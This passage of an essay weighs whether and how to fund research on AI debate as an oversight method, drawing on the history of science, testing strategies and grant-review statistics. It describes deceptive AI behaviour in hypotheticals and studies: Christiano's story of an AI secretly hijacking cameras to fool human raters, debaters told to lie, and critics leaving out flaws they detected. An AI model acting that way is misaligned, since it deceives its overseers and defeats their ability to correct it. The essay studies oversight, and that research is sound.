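Cyc never clearly reached that point. The project became a company, Cycorp, and by 2017 it had spent more than 1,000 person-years and collected over 20 million statements. Clients used Cyc for particular jobs, such as searching medical records, so the money wasn't entirely wasted. But programs that learned from large amounts of text eventually showed far more everyday knowledge, and they drew little on Cyc.

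Lenat's team could always count the statements in Cyc, but nobody knew how many would be enough. Whenever Cyc failed to understand something, the team could reasonably say the system needed more knowledge. Supporters of debate could likewise respond to failures by saying the method needs stronger models.

#### What separates them

The two successful programmes, quantum computing and neural networks, could measure progress towards what they lacked. Quantum researchers could compare their error rates with the threshold they needed to reach. Neural network researchers had no threshold, but their networks already worked on small images. The Fifth Generation project measured speed and Cyc measured size, both of which could rise for years without bringing the projects closer to their goals. For debate, the gap between critic and judge seems a better measure than general capability.

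The programmes also differed in who had to supply the missing condition. Companies developed fast graphics chips for video games, so CIFAR could support neural networks cheaply while it waited. Quantum researchers had to improve their qubits themselves, at great expense. AI companies are already paying for the stronger models that debate needs, so its funders are in a position more like CIFAR's and can afford to keep a small group working on the method even if its chances are modest.

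These lessons are plausible, but they come from four cases whose outcomes were already known, and many other explanations would fit them equally well.

### The programmes nobody remembers

People who argue from precedent usually start with a success, such as neural networks, and then look back at those who doubted it. This produces *survivorship bias*, the mistake of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted while ignoring those that disappeared. Historians have much more reason to write about the years when Hinton's work had little support than about an equally determined researcher who turned out to be wrong.

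A funder who reads about ten research programmes that stalled and later succeeded can't learn from them how often stalled programmes recover, because the ten histories would be just as inspiring if recovery were rare. Ten recoveries would be half of the total if 20 programmes had stalled, but only 1% if 1,000 had.

Adding a few well-known failures doesn't fix this. The 50% success rate among the four programmes above comes from choosing two successes and two failures. The two failures, the Fifth Generation project and Cyc, are also unusual because they were large enough to attract attention. Most failed programmes probably end when a grant runs out or a student changes subject. Lederberg's first experiment would have left almost no trace if he hadn't become famous and mentioned it in a letter.

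Looking back at revived ideas also makes persistence seem wiser than it was. Hinton kept working on neural networks after most of his colleagues had lost interest, and he was right. But the scientists who kept defending cold fusion were also persistent, as were those who thought an injection could transfer memories between animals. If people with good and bad ideas are about equally stubborn, a researcher's confidence is poor evidence that the idea is good.

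Some programmes can't yet be counted as successes or failures. Quantum error correction would have looked like a failure to anyone judging it in 2010, but supporters of an unsuccessful programme can always say it needs another decade. Counting a programme as revived when only one part of it survives, as with McClintock's theory, is also a mistake.

### What a fair sample would need

A better estimate would start with a list of programmes drawn up before anyone knew how they would end, such as every grant that one agency awarded between, say, 1975 and 1985. A historian could then pick out the grants whose applications named something that didn't exist yet. Whoever picks them shouldn't know the outcomes. The list would have to include projects that nobody has mentioned since, and rejected applications too if the agency had kept them.

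The historian would then set a date for judging the results, such as 30 years after the grant, and decide in advance what counts as success. For each programme, they would record whether the missing condition arrived and whether the method then worked. Suppose the list has 140 programmes. The condition arrives for 70 of them, and 14 of those succeed. The success rate is 10% overall, but 20% among programmes where the condition arrived. The 20% figure is more useful to someone who is deciding whether to fund debate and already expects much stronger models soon.

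A sample of 140 could estimate a rate of about 10% to within roughly five percentage points. With a sample of only 30 programmes, the true rate could still be as high as about 10% even if none had succeeded.

Funders also need to know whether early money made a difference. A programme might succeed after years of support even though a group that started when the tool it needed arrived would have done just as well. A historian could compare pairs of similar ideas, one with steady funding and one without, to see how long each took to succeed once it became feasible. They would also need to record what the early work cost and whether anyone used it elsewhere, since an unsuccessful programme can still produce a method as useful as the one Lederberg took from his failed experiment.

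Even a good sample would describe typical past programmes, most of which waited for tools that improved much more slowly than AI models do now. It could give a funder a starting estimate for a method such as debate. The funder would then have to adjust that estimate using evidence about debate itself, such as trends across model sizes, and could fund the work in stages to limit the money lost if the estimate is wrong.

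## How to test a method before the models it needs exist

Funders need evidence about debate before anyone has built the debaters that the theory describes. Paying for research on a method requires much less evidence than relying on it to train a powerful model.

### Believing in a method and working on it

The philosopher Larry Laudan drew this distinction for scientific theories. Scientists *accept* a theory when they treat it as true, and *pursue* it when they think it deserves more work, whether or not they believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, Laudan proposed in 1977 that scientists should accept the line of research that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is now solving them fastest.

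Cabrera thinks both sides have confused the two in the dispute over string theory, a theory of fundamental physics that no experiment has confirmed. Critics accuse string theorists of betraying the scientific method, and some defenders want to widen the method to include them. Neither is necessary if physicists claim only that the theory is worth working on. Similarly, showing that debate can't yet be trusted with a superhuman model gives developers a good reason not to rely on it, but doesn't show that funders should stop paying for research on it.

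Under Laudan's rule for pursuit, a method with no practical successes could still be worth pursuing if it is solving problems quickly. The rule is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as one problem. Astronomers could count the motions of the planets as one problem or as eight. A supporter of debate could count every new theorem as a solved problem, while a sceptic might count only one problem, getting a real judge to the right answer, and consider it still mostly unsolved.

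In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) instead propose comparing what scientists can expect to learn from an idea with the resources needed to work on it. By this standard, the best experiments are informative whatever the result. Before 2012, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. Many debate experiments aren't like this, because researchers learn little from a failure if the critic was no better than the judge.

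### Whether the programme predicts anything new

A funder would also want to know whether researchers are learning from their failures or just explaining them away. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he thought a research programme has a *hard core* of claims its scientists refuse to give up and a *protective belt* of other assumptions they can change when a prediction fails. If a planet strayed from its calculated path, for example, Newton's followers kept his laws and looked for another body pulling on it. Lakatos saw nothing wrong with such changes, and called a programme *progressive* if they led to new predictions and some of those came true, and *degenerating* if they didn't.

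*The methodology of scientific research programmes* (Lakatos, 1978) gives the example of Edmond Halley, who watched a comet briefly and used Newton's theory to calculate that it would return in 72 years. The comet returned as he predicted, after both he and Newton had died.

In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of debate is the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The protective belt includes the number of turns, the word limits and the choice of judge. When long critiques began to win almost every debate at Google DeepMind, the team limited their length, which was sensible but didn't predict anything new. The gap between critic and judge that Elasky and colleagues identified is more promising, because researchers could use it to predict which pairs of models will benefit from debate. It doesn't count as a successful prediction yet, since they worked it out from the same five pairs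 it explains. Lakatos later allowed known facts to support a programme, but only if the programme hadn't been designed to explain them. Researchers could test the idea by measuring the gap in ten new pairs and publishing a forecast for each before running the debates.

Lakatos wrote that "one must treat budding programmes leniently" because they can take decades to make a successful prediction. But he would have expected them to start making risky predictions eventually. He also warned about programmes that only solve problems they have created. Debate theorists repair one set of rules, find a flaw in the new set, and repair that. This is progress if each version requires less of real models and judges than the one before, as the 2023 version did by dropping the need for unlimited computing power.

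The test is a poor rule for cutting off money. In 1974 Peter Urbach, encouraged by Lakatos, argued that the programme of explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported that scores had risen too much between generations of the same populations for heredity to explain the rise, and the environmental programme became the stronger one. Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, argued more generally that funders who drop every degenerating programme will lose some that would have recovered, but if they ignore the test, it is hard to see what it is for. Lakatos replied that he was only appraising programmes, not advising anyone, an unfinished answer according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A funder can still ask a research group to write down its predictions before each experiment, so that after a few years there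 is at least a record to argue about.

### Three ways to "buy the future"

Good predictions about debate have to be about models that don't exist yet. Irving suggested studying them through the nearest available models, small experiments and theory, which he described to 80,000 Hours as ways to "buy the future". He said AI companies mostly rely on the nearest available models.

Training the nearest available model exposes more practical problems than the other two ways, because the model has real weaknesses, finds real ways to cheat, and goes through training close to what developers would use. A theorist might not have foreseen the long critiques at Google DeepMind, for example. But the nearest model may still lack the condition the method needs, and the other two ways are attempts to supply that condition artificially.

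### What a proof establishes

The proofs about debate rest on assumptions about what the debaters can compute, how reliable the judge is on small questions, and what kind of argument the debaters use. If these assumptions all hold, honest play wins however clever the liar is, which no experiment on present models can show. The proofs do not establish that the assumptions hold.

Irving would like to use a mathematical model in which an AI has a large collection of rules of thumb that are better than any person's but still fallible and limited. He says nobody can yet prove that any existing method of scalable oversight would work in that setting.

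Researchers can check some assumptions long before they have the right models. For example, the 2025 rules for debate require stable arguments, in which a few mistakes rarely change the conclusion. A research group could take 50 arguments that experts have already broken down into small claims, give each claim a 1% chance of being reversed, and ask the experts how often the conclusion would change. If it changed 30% of the time, the fragility measure *ρ* would be at least 30 for those arguments. Finding values this high on most questions that matter to developers would count against these rules, and more capable debaters wouldn't help if the questions had no sturdier arguments. Unlike quantum error correction, debate has no threshold to aim for, but researchers could start measuring how well its assumptions hold.

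### Looking for a story in which the method fails

Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, uses a quicker form of theory. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes alternating between thinking of a training method that might prevent an AI from deliberately deceiving people and resisting correction, and trying to tell a plausible story in which the method fails. If the story is consistent with what he knows about the world, he rejects or changes the method, even if the story is unlikely.

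His simplest story is about human feedback. An AI predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted videos. The AI understands the world better than they do, so it finds a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and makes them show a wonderful fake future, and the raters choose that plan.

Adding AI assistants or debaters should help, because they could warn people about the tampering. Christiano's next story describes how this could fail. The AI learned how the world works through an enormous search over possible models of physics, far larger than any calculation it can do while answering a question. It can predict what happens off camera, such as which program a computer is running, but it can't break the search into pieces for debaters to argue about. Developers who refuse to use its predictions fall behind their competitors, while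 those who use them can't find out whether a plan involves tampering off camera. A stronger model would probably come from an even larger search, so it isn't clear that more capability would close the gap.

He also looks for flaws in his own stories. In one, an AI simulated the world atom by atom, which made it useless for answering questions about anything people care about. He then noticed that the AI couldn't simulate the computer it was running on in that much detail, so the story was impossible. He couldn't rule out a more realistic version, in which the AI had a simpler but still alien picture of the world.

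Researchers can study a method that depends on more capable models by assuming those capabilities already exist. For debate, they can assume that the debaters are as good as anyone could hope and work out whether the method would still fail. If it would, waiting for stronger models is a mistake, and a few weeks of thought might save years of work.

Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible story of how it would fail at 25–50%. He also thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments mattered, so he wanted people to work on both theory and experiments. Even if a method looked good in theory, researchers would still have to measure its costs and make it work in practice, which he expected to take far more money than the theory.

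His standard can be too strict. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out that training doesn't deliberately search for a harmful model, as an adversary would. If harmful models are possible but extremely rare, the risk depends on how often training produces them. The same is true of obfuscated arguments. A separate problem is that a method may have no known failure story only because few people have tried to break it.

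### People in place of debaters

The most direct way to get capable debaters is to hire people. This simulates the first missing condition, which is debaters who can find each other's errors and keep up a long argument.

Bowman (2023) explained in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that his colleagues at New York University used human debaters because language models were only just becoming able to do the task. The students debated for several hours a week over several months. Judges, who saw only the passages of a story that the debaters quoted, reached about 84% accuracy in the later part of the study. They were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Debate transcripts were also 68% as long as consultancy transcripts, because a judge facing a lone consultant had to ask many more questions.

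This kind of experiment helps show why a method fails. If a set of rules works with skilled people but fails with models, the models are probably too weak. If it fails with skilled people, a model that argues about as well as they do will probably fail too, which is why Barnes's physics debates are still important. In the New York experiment, debate helped, but judges were still confidently wrong on 6 or 7% of the questions, even after months of practice. Better debaters might reduce that figure, but some of the errors may come from the judges.

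Human debaters differ from future models in important ways. They can't read a million pages of evidence, practise against copies of themselves 100,000 times, or discover a trick that works on judges for reasons nobody understands. They also have ordinary human motives. Good results with human debaters therefore show that the rules can work, but not that training an AI on those rules will produce the same behaviour.

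### A model between the novice and the expert

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested another stand-in, called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts, such as medical questions that it answers better than the general public but less well than doctors. The non-experts then try to get the best answers they can from the model without the experts' help, and the experts check the answers at the end.

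The test imitates a situation in which the supervisor is less capable than the model and needs help, but someone else knows the correct answers. Researchers can report how much of the gap between non-experts and experts the method closes. Suppose non-experts alone get 40% of the questions right and experts get 80%. If non-experts using debate get 65%, debate has closed 25 of the 40 percentage points. Non-experts using debate should also do better than the model alone, because otherwise they could have accepted its answers without debate.

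In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tried a basic version in which people answered difficult multiple-choice questions while talking to an unreliable chatbot. These people did better than either the chatbot or unaided people, though not as well as experts. Bowman's group then helped to build GPQA, a harder set of questions written by people with doctoral-level training in physics, chemistry or biology. Specialists in the same subfield could answer them, but scientists from other fields did poorly even after searching the web for half an hour or more. In late 2023, GPT-4 with a search tool got only 39% right, and Bowman said that models weren't yet good enough to debate the questions. By 2026, Elasky and colleagues described graduate-level science questions as something frontier models succeed at. Models good enough for that experiment now exist, but researchers will need harder questions once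 models overtake the experts too.

Sandwiching can't reveal mistakes that experts and non-experts share. If a certain kind of wrong argument convinces everybody, the expert will mark the wrong answer as correct and the method will appear to have worked. Bowman considered such blind spots one of the main reasons to doubt debate and thought that scientists had surprisingly little evidence about them. Sandwiching also doesn't show what happens when the model is better than every expert, which is the situation the method is for.

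### Weakening the judge

Using a handicapped AI judge instead of people is cheaper. Researchers have handicapped the judge by hiding text from it, using a smaller model, or taking away its tools. Each method leaves the judge needing help, but creates a different kind of ignorance.

A judge who can't see a story mostly needs somebody to find the right passage. Hiding the story therefore imitates a supervisor who lacks information, but not one who has all the information and can't understand it. Bowman also noticed that if the debate goes on long enough, the debaters will have quoted the whole story, and the judge can ignore the arguments and read it. So hiding text isn't a good way to test the long debates that the theory depends on.

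A smaller model lacks skill, which is closer to the real problem. But it also tends to repeat a critic's claims without checking them, which a careful person might not do. Debate may therefore fail because of a fault that future supervisors won't have, and even if it succeeds, researchers still don't know whether people would use the same arguments well.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) tried the third handicap in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. On school mathematics problems, they gave some debaters a calculator but didn't give one to the judge, GPT-4o-mini. This gives researchers precise control over what the judge lacks, but arithmetic errors are a narrow weakness, and a judge can often trust a calculation without understanding an argument.

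The more important part of their work is about how to score such tests. Most experiments report the judge's accuracy, which can be misleading while models are mostly honest. Imagine a judge who believes whatever it hears. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, free to choose a side, argued for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would look excellent while providing no oversight at all. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instead measure how much better a model does by telling the truth:

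log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>.

Here *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after a model argues for it, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability it gives to the wrong answer after a model argues for that. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, so training would reward honesty. If *p*<sub>false</sub> is 0.9 instead, the difference is about −0.12, and training would reward lying even though the judge usually believes honest models too. A judge that fully believes every argument gives both answers the same probability, so the difference is zero.

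Debate did best on this measure, and honesty gave debaters a greater advantage when they were more persuasive. Consultancy showed no such trend. The researchers present this as a way to extrapolate to stronger models, and they acknowledge its limits. They used 100 questions, one judge and five debaters, two of which were copies of others with a calculator added. They also had to tell the models to lie, and a model that lies on instruction may not behave much like one that has learned to deceive.

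None of these handicaps tests whether training reaches the honest strategy. Researchers could test that with a small game in which they know the right move at every step, such as the dispute over the sum of 1,024 numbers. They could give both players the true total of every block, so that neither lacks any ability, and train them only on who wins. If the players still didn't learn to play honestly, the rules or the training algorithm would be at fault, and stronger models would be unlikely to fix the problem. Success would prove much less, because winning arguments about alignment is harder to learn than adding numbers.

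### Methods that needed a larger model

Supporters of debate can point to methods that failed on small language models and worked on larger ones. The best-known is *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the examples given to a model include the reasoning as well as the answer. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested it in 2022 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It raised the score of the largest version of Google's PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%, while the score of the 8-billion-parameter version fell from 4.9% to 4.1%.

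A drop that small could be chance, since the test has only 1,319 problems. But the group tried seven models from three families, each with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and all seven got worse. Small models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. A funder who saw only those seven results could reasonably have given up on the idea.

A method can change from harmful to helpful as models get better at each step. Suppose a problem takes four steps, and a model that answers without writing them down is right 5% of the time. If it writes the steps and gets each one right 40% of the time, it solves about 2.6% of the problems. At 60% it solves 13%, and at 87% it solves 57%. Researchers with small models could have learned more from checking individual steps than from counting final answers, because accuracy on each step would have shown how much models had to improve before the method worked.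 For debate, the critic's lead over the judge may be a similar measure.

*Instruction tuning*, which trains a model on many tasks described in words so that it can follow instructions for new ones, has a similar history. In 2021 another Google team found that it helped models with 68 billion parameters or more on unfamiliar tasks and hurt those with 8 billion or fewer. A year later Google researchers used about 1,800 tasks and a different type of model, and saw improvements even at 80 million parameters. The original threshold was partly due to how the first team trained its models. Small models also learned to reason in steps once researchers trained them on reasoning written by large ones. So when debate fails on today's models, a better training method might help sooner than a larger model would.

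The most relevant example is AI-written critique. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that larger models were better critics, but that the flaws in their own answers were harder to find. Larger models could use their critiques to improve their work, and on most tasks they were still better at finding their own flaws. This is encouraging for debate because it suggests that a critic's skill can grow faster than the difficulty of its job. But even the large models seemed able to detect some flaws that they left out of their critiques. Elasky and colleagues note that in later work on code, model-written critiques again helped people find mistakes but sometimes described problems that weren't there.

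These examples show that a capability-dependent method can work, but they are a poor guide to how often such methods work because of survivorship bias. Nobody keeps a list of prompts that made both small and large models worse.

### Whether the jumps are real

Deciding when to fund a method would be much easier if its usefulness rose gradually as models became more capable, because researchers could then extend the trend. In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected many abilities that seemed to be missing in small models and to appear suddenly in large ones. They called these abilities *emergent* and said that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

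Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, it scores about 3%. At 80% it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. When the three researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps in GPT-3's results became smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give full credit or none.

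A test can also be too small to detect early progress. If a model's success rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, a test of 50 questions will usually show one success or none in both cases.

This is a strong argument about the scores, but the jumps still matter, because a developer who needs a correct answer can't use one with only four correct digits. A smooth measure is also easier to find after a jump than before it. Before chain-of-thought prompting worked, someone would have had to guess that the accuracy of written steps was the measure to track. Schaeffer and others later found that even ordinary multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast, because they depend on how a model's probabilities for the wrong answers change, as well as its probability for the right one.

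Some forecasts of what larger models can do have worked. OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that if they trained small models directly on a task, the jump in ability appeared at a smaller size. In some cases this let them predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. This method only looks a short way ahead, but debate researchers could copy it. They could train today's critics on thousands of solutions with known errors, check that the critics now outperformed the judge, and test whether debate then helped. This would imitate the next generation of critics on at least one kind of problem.

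### Trends that turned round

Even a smooth trend can mislead, because it may reverse in larger models. In 2022 a group of researchers offered prizes for tasks on which larger models did worse, and chose 11. One task was to judge whether a bet was good, given its odds and its result. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5 is bad even if it wins. Larger models were more likely to be swayed by the result, but GPT-4 got all the questions right. Google researchers later tested a wider range of models on the 11 tasks. As models grew, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, and kept falling on four.

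A sceptic who sees debate getting worse across three generations of models therefore can't be sure that it will keep getting worse. Nor can supporters be sure that an improvement will last. By 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School had found that asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly improved the answers of models already trained to reason, and made them take 20 to 80% longer. Step-by-step prompting had gone from harmful to very useful to nearly redundant in about three years. Debate could follow the same course if judges learn to find errors for themselves. Its benefit fell when Elasky and colleagues used a stronger judge, which is an early sign that it might.

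A trend is more convincing if researchers know what is driving it. The accuracy of each reasoning step explains why chain-of-thought prompting began to help, which final scores alone can't do. For debate, researchers would want to track how much more capable the critic is than the judge, how often the judge checks the claims it hears, and how much of an advantage honesty gives a debater, while keeping the rules and tasks the same. If the first two rose but honesty's advantage didn't, the usual explanation that the models are still too weak would be hard to defend.

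No single test imitates all four missing conditions, so a funder would want results from several of them.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show | A result that should lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Honest play wins if the assumptions hold | Whether they do hold, or whether training finds honest play | Typical arguments turn out to be too fragile for the theorem |
| Failure story | A way the method could fail even with excellent debaters | How often that failure would happen | The story survives years of attempts to fix the method or find a contradiction |
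| Human debaters | Whether the rules work with able debaters | What a model would learn from training on the same rules | Skilled debaters can't get careful judges to the right answer |
| Sandwiching | Whether non-experts can use a model that knows more than they do | Errors that experts also make | Non-experts do no better than the model alone |
| Judge with hidden text | Whether debaters bring out the right evidence | Whether the judge can follow a hard argument | The benefit disappears when the judge can see the text |
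| Smaller judge, or one without tools | Whether debate helps a less skilled judge | Whether people would respond in the same way | The judge follows a false critique as readily as a true one |
| Small game with known best moves | Whether training can find honest play | Whether it would do so in real arguments | Players with all the information they need still learn to lie |
| Training the nearest models | Practical faults and ways of cheating | Behaviour beyond human level | Lying pays even with a capable critic and a careful judge |
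| Trend across model sizes | Whether the missing condition is getting closer | Whether the trend will continue | The critic's lead grows and the judge checks its claims, but accuracy doesn't improve |

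## How to divide a research budget when nobody knows which method will work

Human debaters, weakened judges and small training games all cost money, so a funder has to choose which methods to test before seeing any results. At that stage the main evidence is a written proposal and reviewers' opinions of it. The funder can back just the best proposal if those opinions predict success well, but otherwise it makes more sense to back several and choose between them later.

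### How well reviewers pick winners

The best evidence comes from medicine, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has scored grant applications for decades. Economists compared the scores of more than 130,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 with the research those grants produced. Among applicants with similar records, a score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. So the reviewers had noticed something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs didn't show.

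Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20%, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, it would have chosen 58% of those that turned out to be in the more cited half, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

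These results are compatible. Reviewers can recognise a weak proposal, and the few grants with scores in the top two percentiles stood out, but reviewers could barely rank the other good ones. Both analyses cover only NIH-funded grants, and citations are a crude measure of success.

Reviewers also disagree. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications that the NIH had already funded. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* gives earlier estimates of reliability, on a scale where 1 means that a different set of reviewers would produce the same average scores. These estimates ranged from 0.18 to 0.37 across nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and from 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian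 Science Fund.

Reviewers agree more often on which applications to reject than on which to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund weaker applications 81–82% of the time, compared with 33–35% for the top-scoring ones. Some of that gap would appear by chance if reviewers considered few applications good enough to fund. Choosing reviewers more carefully may not help much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors they studied had only small effects.

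Reviewers at some funders agree more closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among the experts who assess proposals for these European Union grants, even before they met to discuss them. But experts can agree and still be wrong about which research will succeed.

Averaging the scores also puts ideas that divide reviewers at a disadvantage, which *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) gives as one reason why science agencies favour safe projects. If two reviewers give an unusual idea 9 out of 10 and a third gives it 3, its average is 7, and it loses to an idea that all three rate at 7.5. Debate is likely to divide reviewers because some experts think stronger models will make it work and others think they never will.

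### Judging AI safety proposals

Judging the quality of AI safety proposals is even harder, since nobody can count the disasters a piece of research prevented. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often safety researchers agree on which proposals are good, and whether AI models share their preferences. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

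Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, they matched 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time when the researcher felt strongly confident. The researchers' opinions were therefore somewhat informative when they felt strongly confident, but this was true of only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion.

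For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that experienced researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%. Almost all the others scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be ten points too high or too low, so small differences between models mean little.

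Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Changing the order of the two proposals moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. These pairs are closer to what a funder has to compare.

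A reader of the *TASTE* announcement calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that both people and models would need longer to reach a considered opinion. Fable 5 did score higher with more effort, up from 48% at its lowest setting. But the benchmark measures which proposals researchers preferred, not whether the projects succeeded. A model that matched the experts perfectly would also share any mistakes they have in common, such as undervaluing a method that depends on conditions that don't exist yet.

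### Starting several methods at once

When reviewers can't rank good proposals, a funder may learn more from small trials than from another round of review. Suppose the values of ten proposals follow a bell curve, and reviewers' scores explain 1% of the variation, as they did among the top fifth of NIH grants. Picking the proposal with the best score gains only about 0.15 standard deviations over picking at random. If the funder pays for a short trial of each proposal, and the trials explain half of the variation, picking the one with the best trial result gains about 1.1 standard deviations, seven times as much.

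The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1961 that a developer who can't tell which design will be best should start several, learn from the early work, and then drop the weaker ones. This is worthwhile when the early work is cheap compared with full development and reveals a lot about the final result.

In 1942 the American atomic bomb project was developing several ways to enrich uranium as well as a way to make plutonium. It gave up on centrifuges that year, and eventually passed the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb through three processes in turn. The project had earlier rejected one of these, thermal diffusion, but the US Navy had kept a small team working on it. Few funders have a budget that large, and people remember the case because it worked. Still, the Navy's team shows how a cheap project outside the main plan can become useful when that plan runs into trouble.

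In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide itself between a promising method and a less promising one. Adding people to a method eventually stops helping much, so the last few researchers on the more promising method might achieve more on the other. Suppose ten researchers can choose between method A, which has at most a 60% chance of success, and method B, which has at most 20%, and only one of the methods can work. The first researcher on either method provides half of its maximum chance, and each additional researcher adds half of what remains. If all ten choose A, the overall chance of success is about 60%. If four of them choose B instead, it is about 78%.

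All ten researchers might correctly believe that A is the better method, so some of them need another reason to work on B. Kitcher thought ambition could be that reason, because a researcher on B would share the credit with fewer people. In this example, if everyone on the successful method gets an equal share of the credit, two of the ten will prefer B, and the overall chance of success rises to about 75%. A funder can get closer to the best division by paying more people to work on B.

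Another philosopher, Kevin Zollman, showed in 2010 that a community can also abandon a good method through bad luck. Suppose a new method works 60% of the time and the old one 50%. Researchers give up on the new one if it works in fewer than half of ten trials, which happens about 17% of the time. If everyone relies on the same ten trials and gives up, nobody will collect the results that would correct the mistake. If four groups each run ten trials and keep the results to themselves, the chance that all four give up is about 0.08%. If they pool all 40 results and apply the same rule, the chance is about 7%.

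Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study failed to find bacteria in people's stomachs, and most researchers stopped looking for a bacterial cause until the 1980s. Early debate experiments with weak models could similarly have led researchers to stop working on debate if every group had treated them as decisive.

In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that limiting communication helps in models like Zollman's only when the problem is hard, for example because there are few researchers or the better method is only slightly better. Debate research does have few teams and small effects. But a funder can protect a minority method by continuing to pay one group to work on it, without asking anyone to keep results secret.

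Funding several methods is safer than funding one only if they can fail for different reasons. Five independent methods with a 20% chance each give a 67% chance that at least one works. Five versions of debate, however, would all fail if training never reached the honest strategy. A funder who already supports debate would therefore gain more protection from, say, a monitor that reads a model's activations than from another set of debate rules.

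Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could have reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and then choose among those at random. New Zealand's Health Research Council already does something similar for one of its grant programmes. A lottery saves reviewers' time and doesn't put unusual ideas at a disadvantage, but in a field as small as alignment it might select several projects that share an assumption. It would work better for choosing between similar proposals once the funder has decided how much to spend on each type of method.

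The UK AI Security Institute used two rounds of review to choose the 60 grants in the Alignment Project. Judging by the NIH's experience, the reviews probably removed weak proposals but did much less to rank the good ones, so it was reasonable to make many modest grants. Funders can also spread money unevenly. Open Philanthropy (2025), now Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research, but marked some as favourites and warned that others would face a higher bar.

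### When spreading stops helping

Dividing a budget among too many groups can leave each with an experiment too small to be useful. The debates Arcadia Alignment generated cost about $500 per question. If a funder divided $500,000 equally among ten groups using that design, each could afford 100 questions. Elasky and colleagues needed nearly 1,000 problems to reliably detect differences of three to five percentage points, so a group with 100 could reliably detect only differences of roughly 10 to 16 points. All ten groups might miss a real improvement that a single group with the full $500,000 would have a fair chance of finding.

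Experienced people are also scarce. A new team needs someone who can tell a promising failure from a pointless one, and funding more teams doesn't create more of these people. If one senior researcher supervises five projects instead of two, all five may suffer. The calculation based on Kitcher's argument also assumes that researchers can move from A to B without becoming less productive, but an interpretability expert might take a year to become useful in complexity theory.

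Funders are also short of staff. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and expects them to direct more than $1 billion a year soon. If 50 people had to give away $1 billion in grants of $500,000, each would make 40 grants a year, or about one every nine days. That would leave little time to look for neglected ideas or read the results of earlier grants. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said a lack of staff had limited its spending in this field, but that it had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

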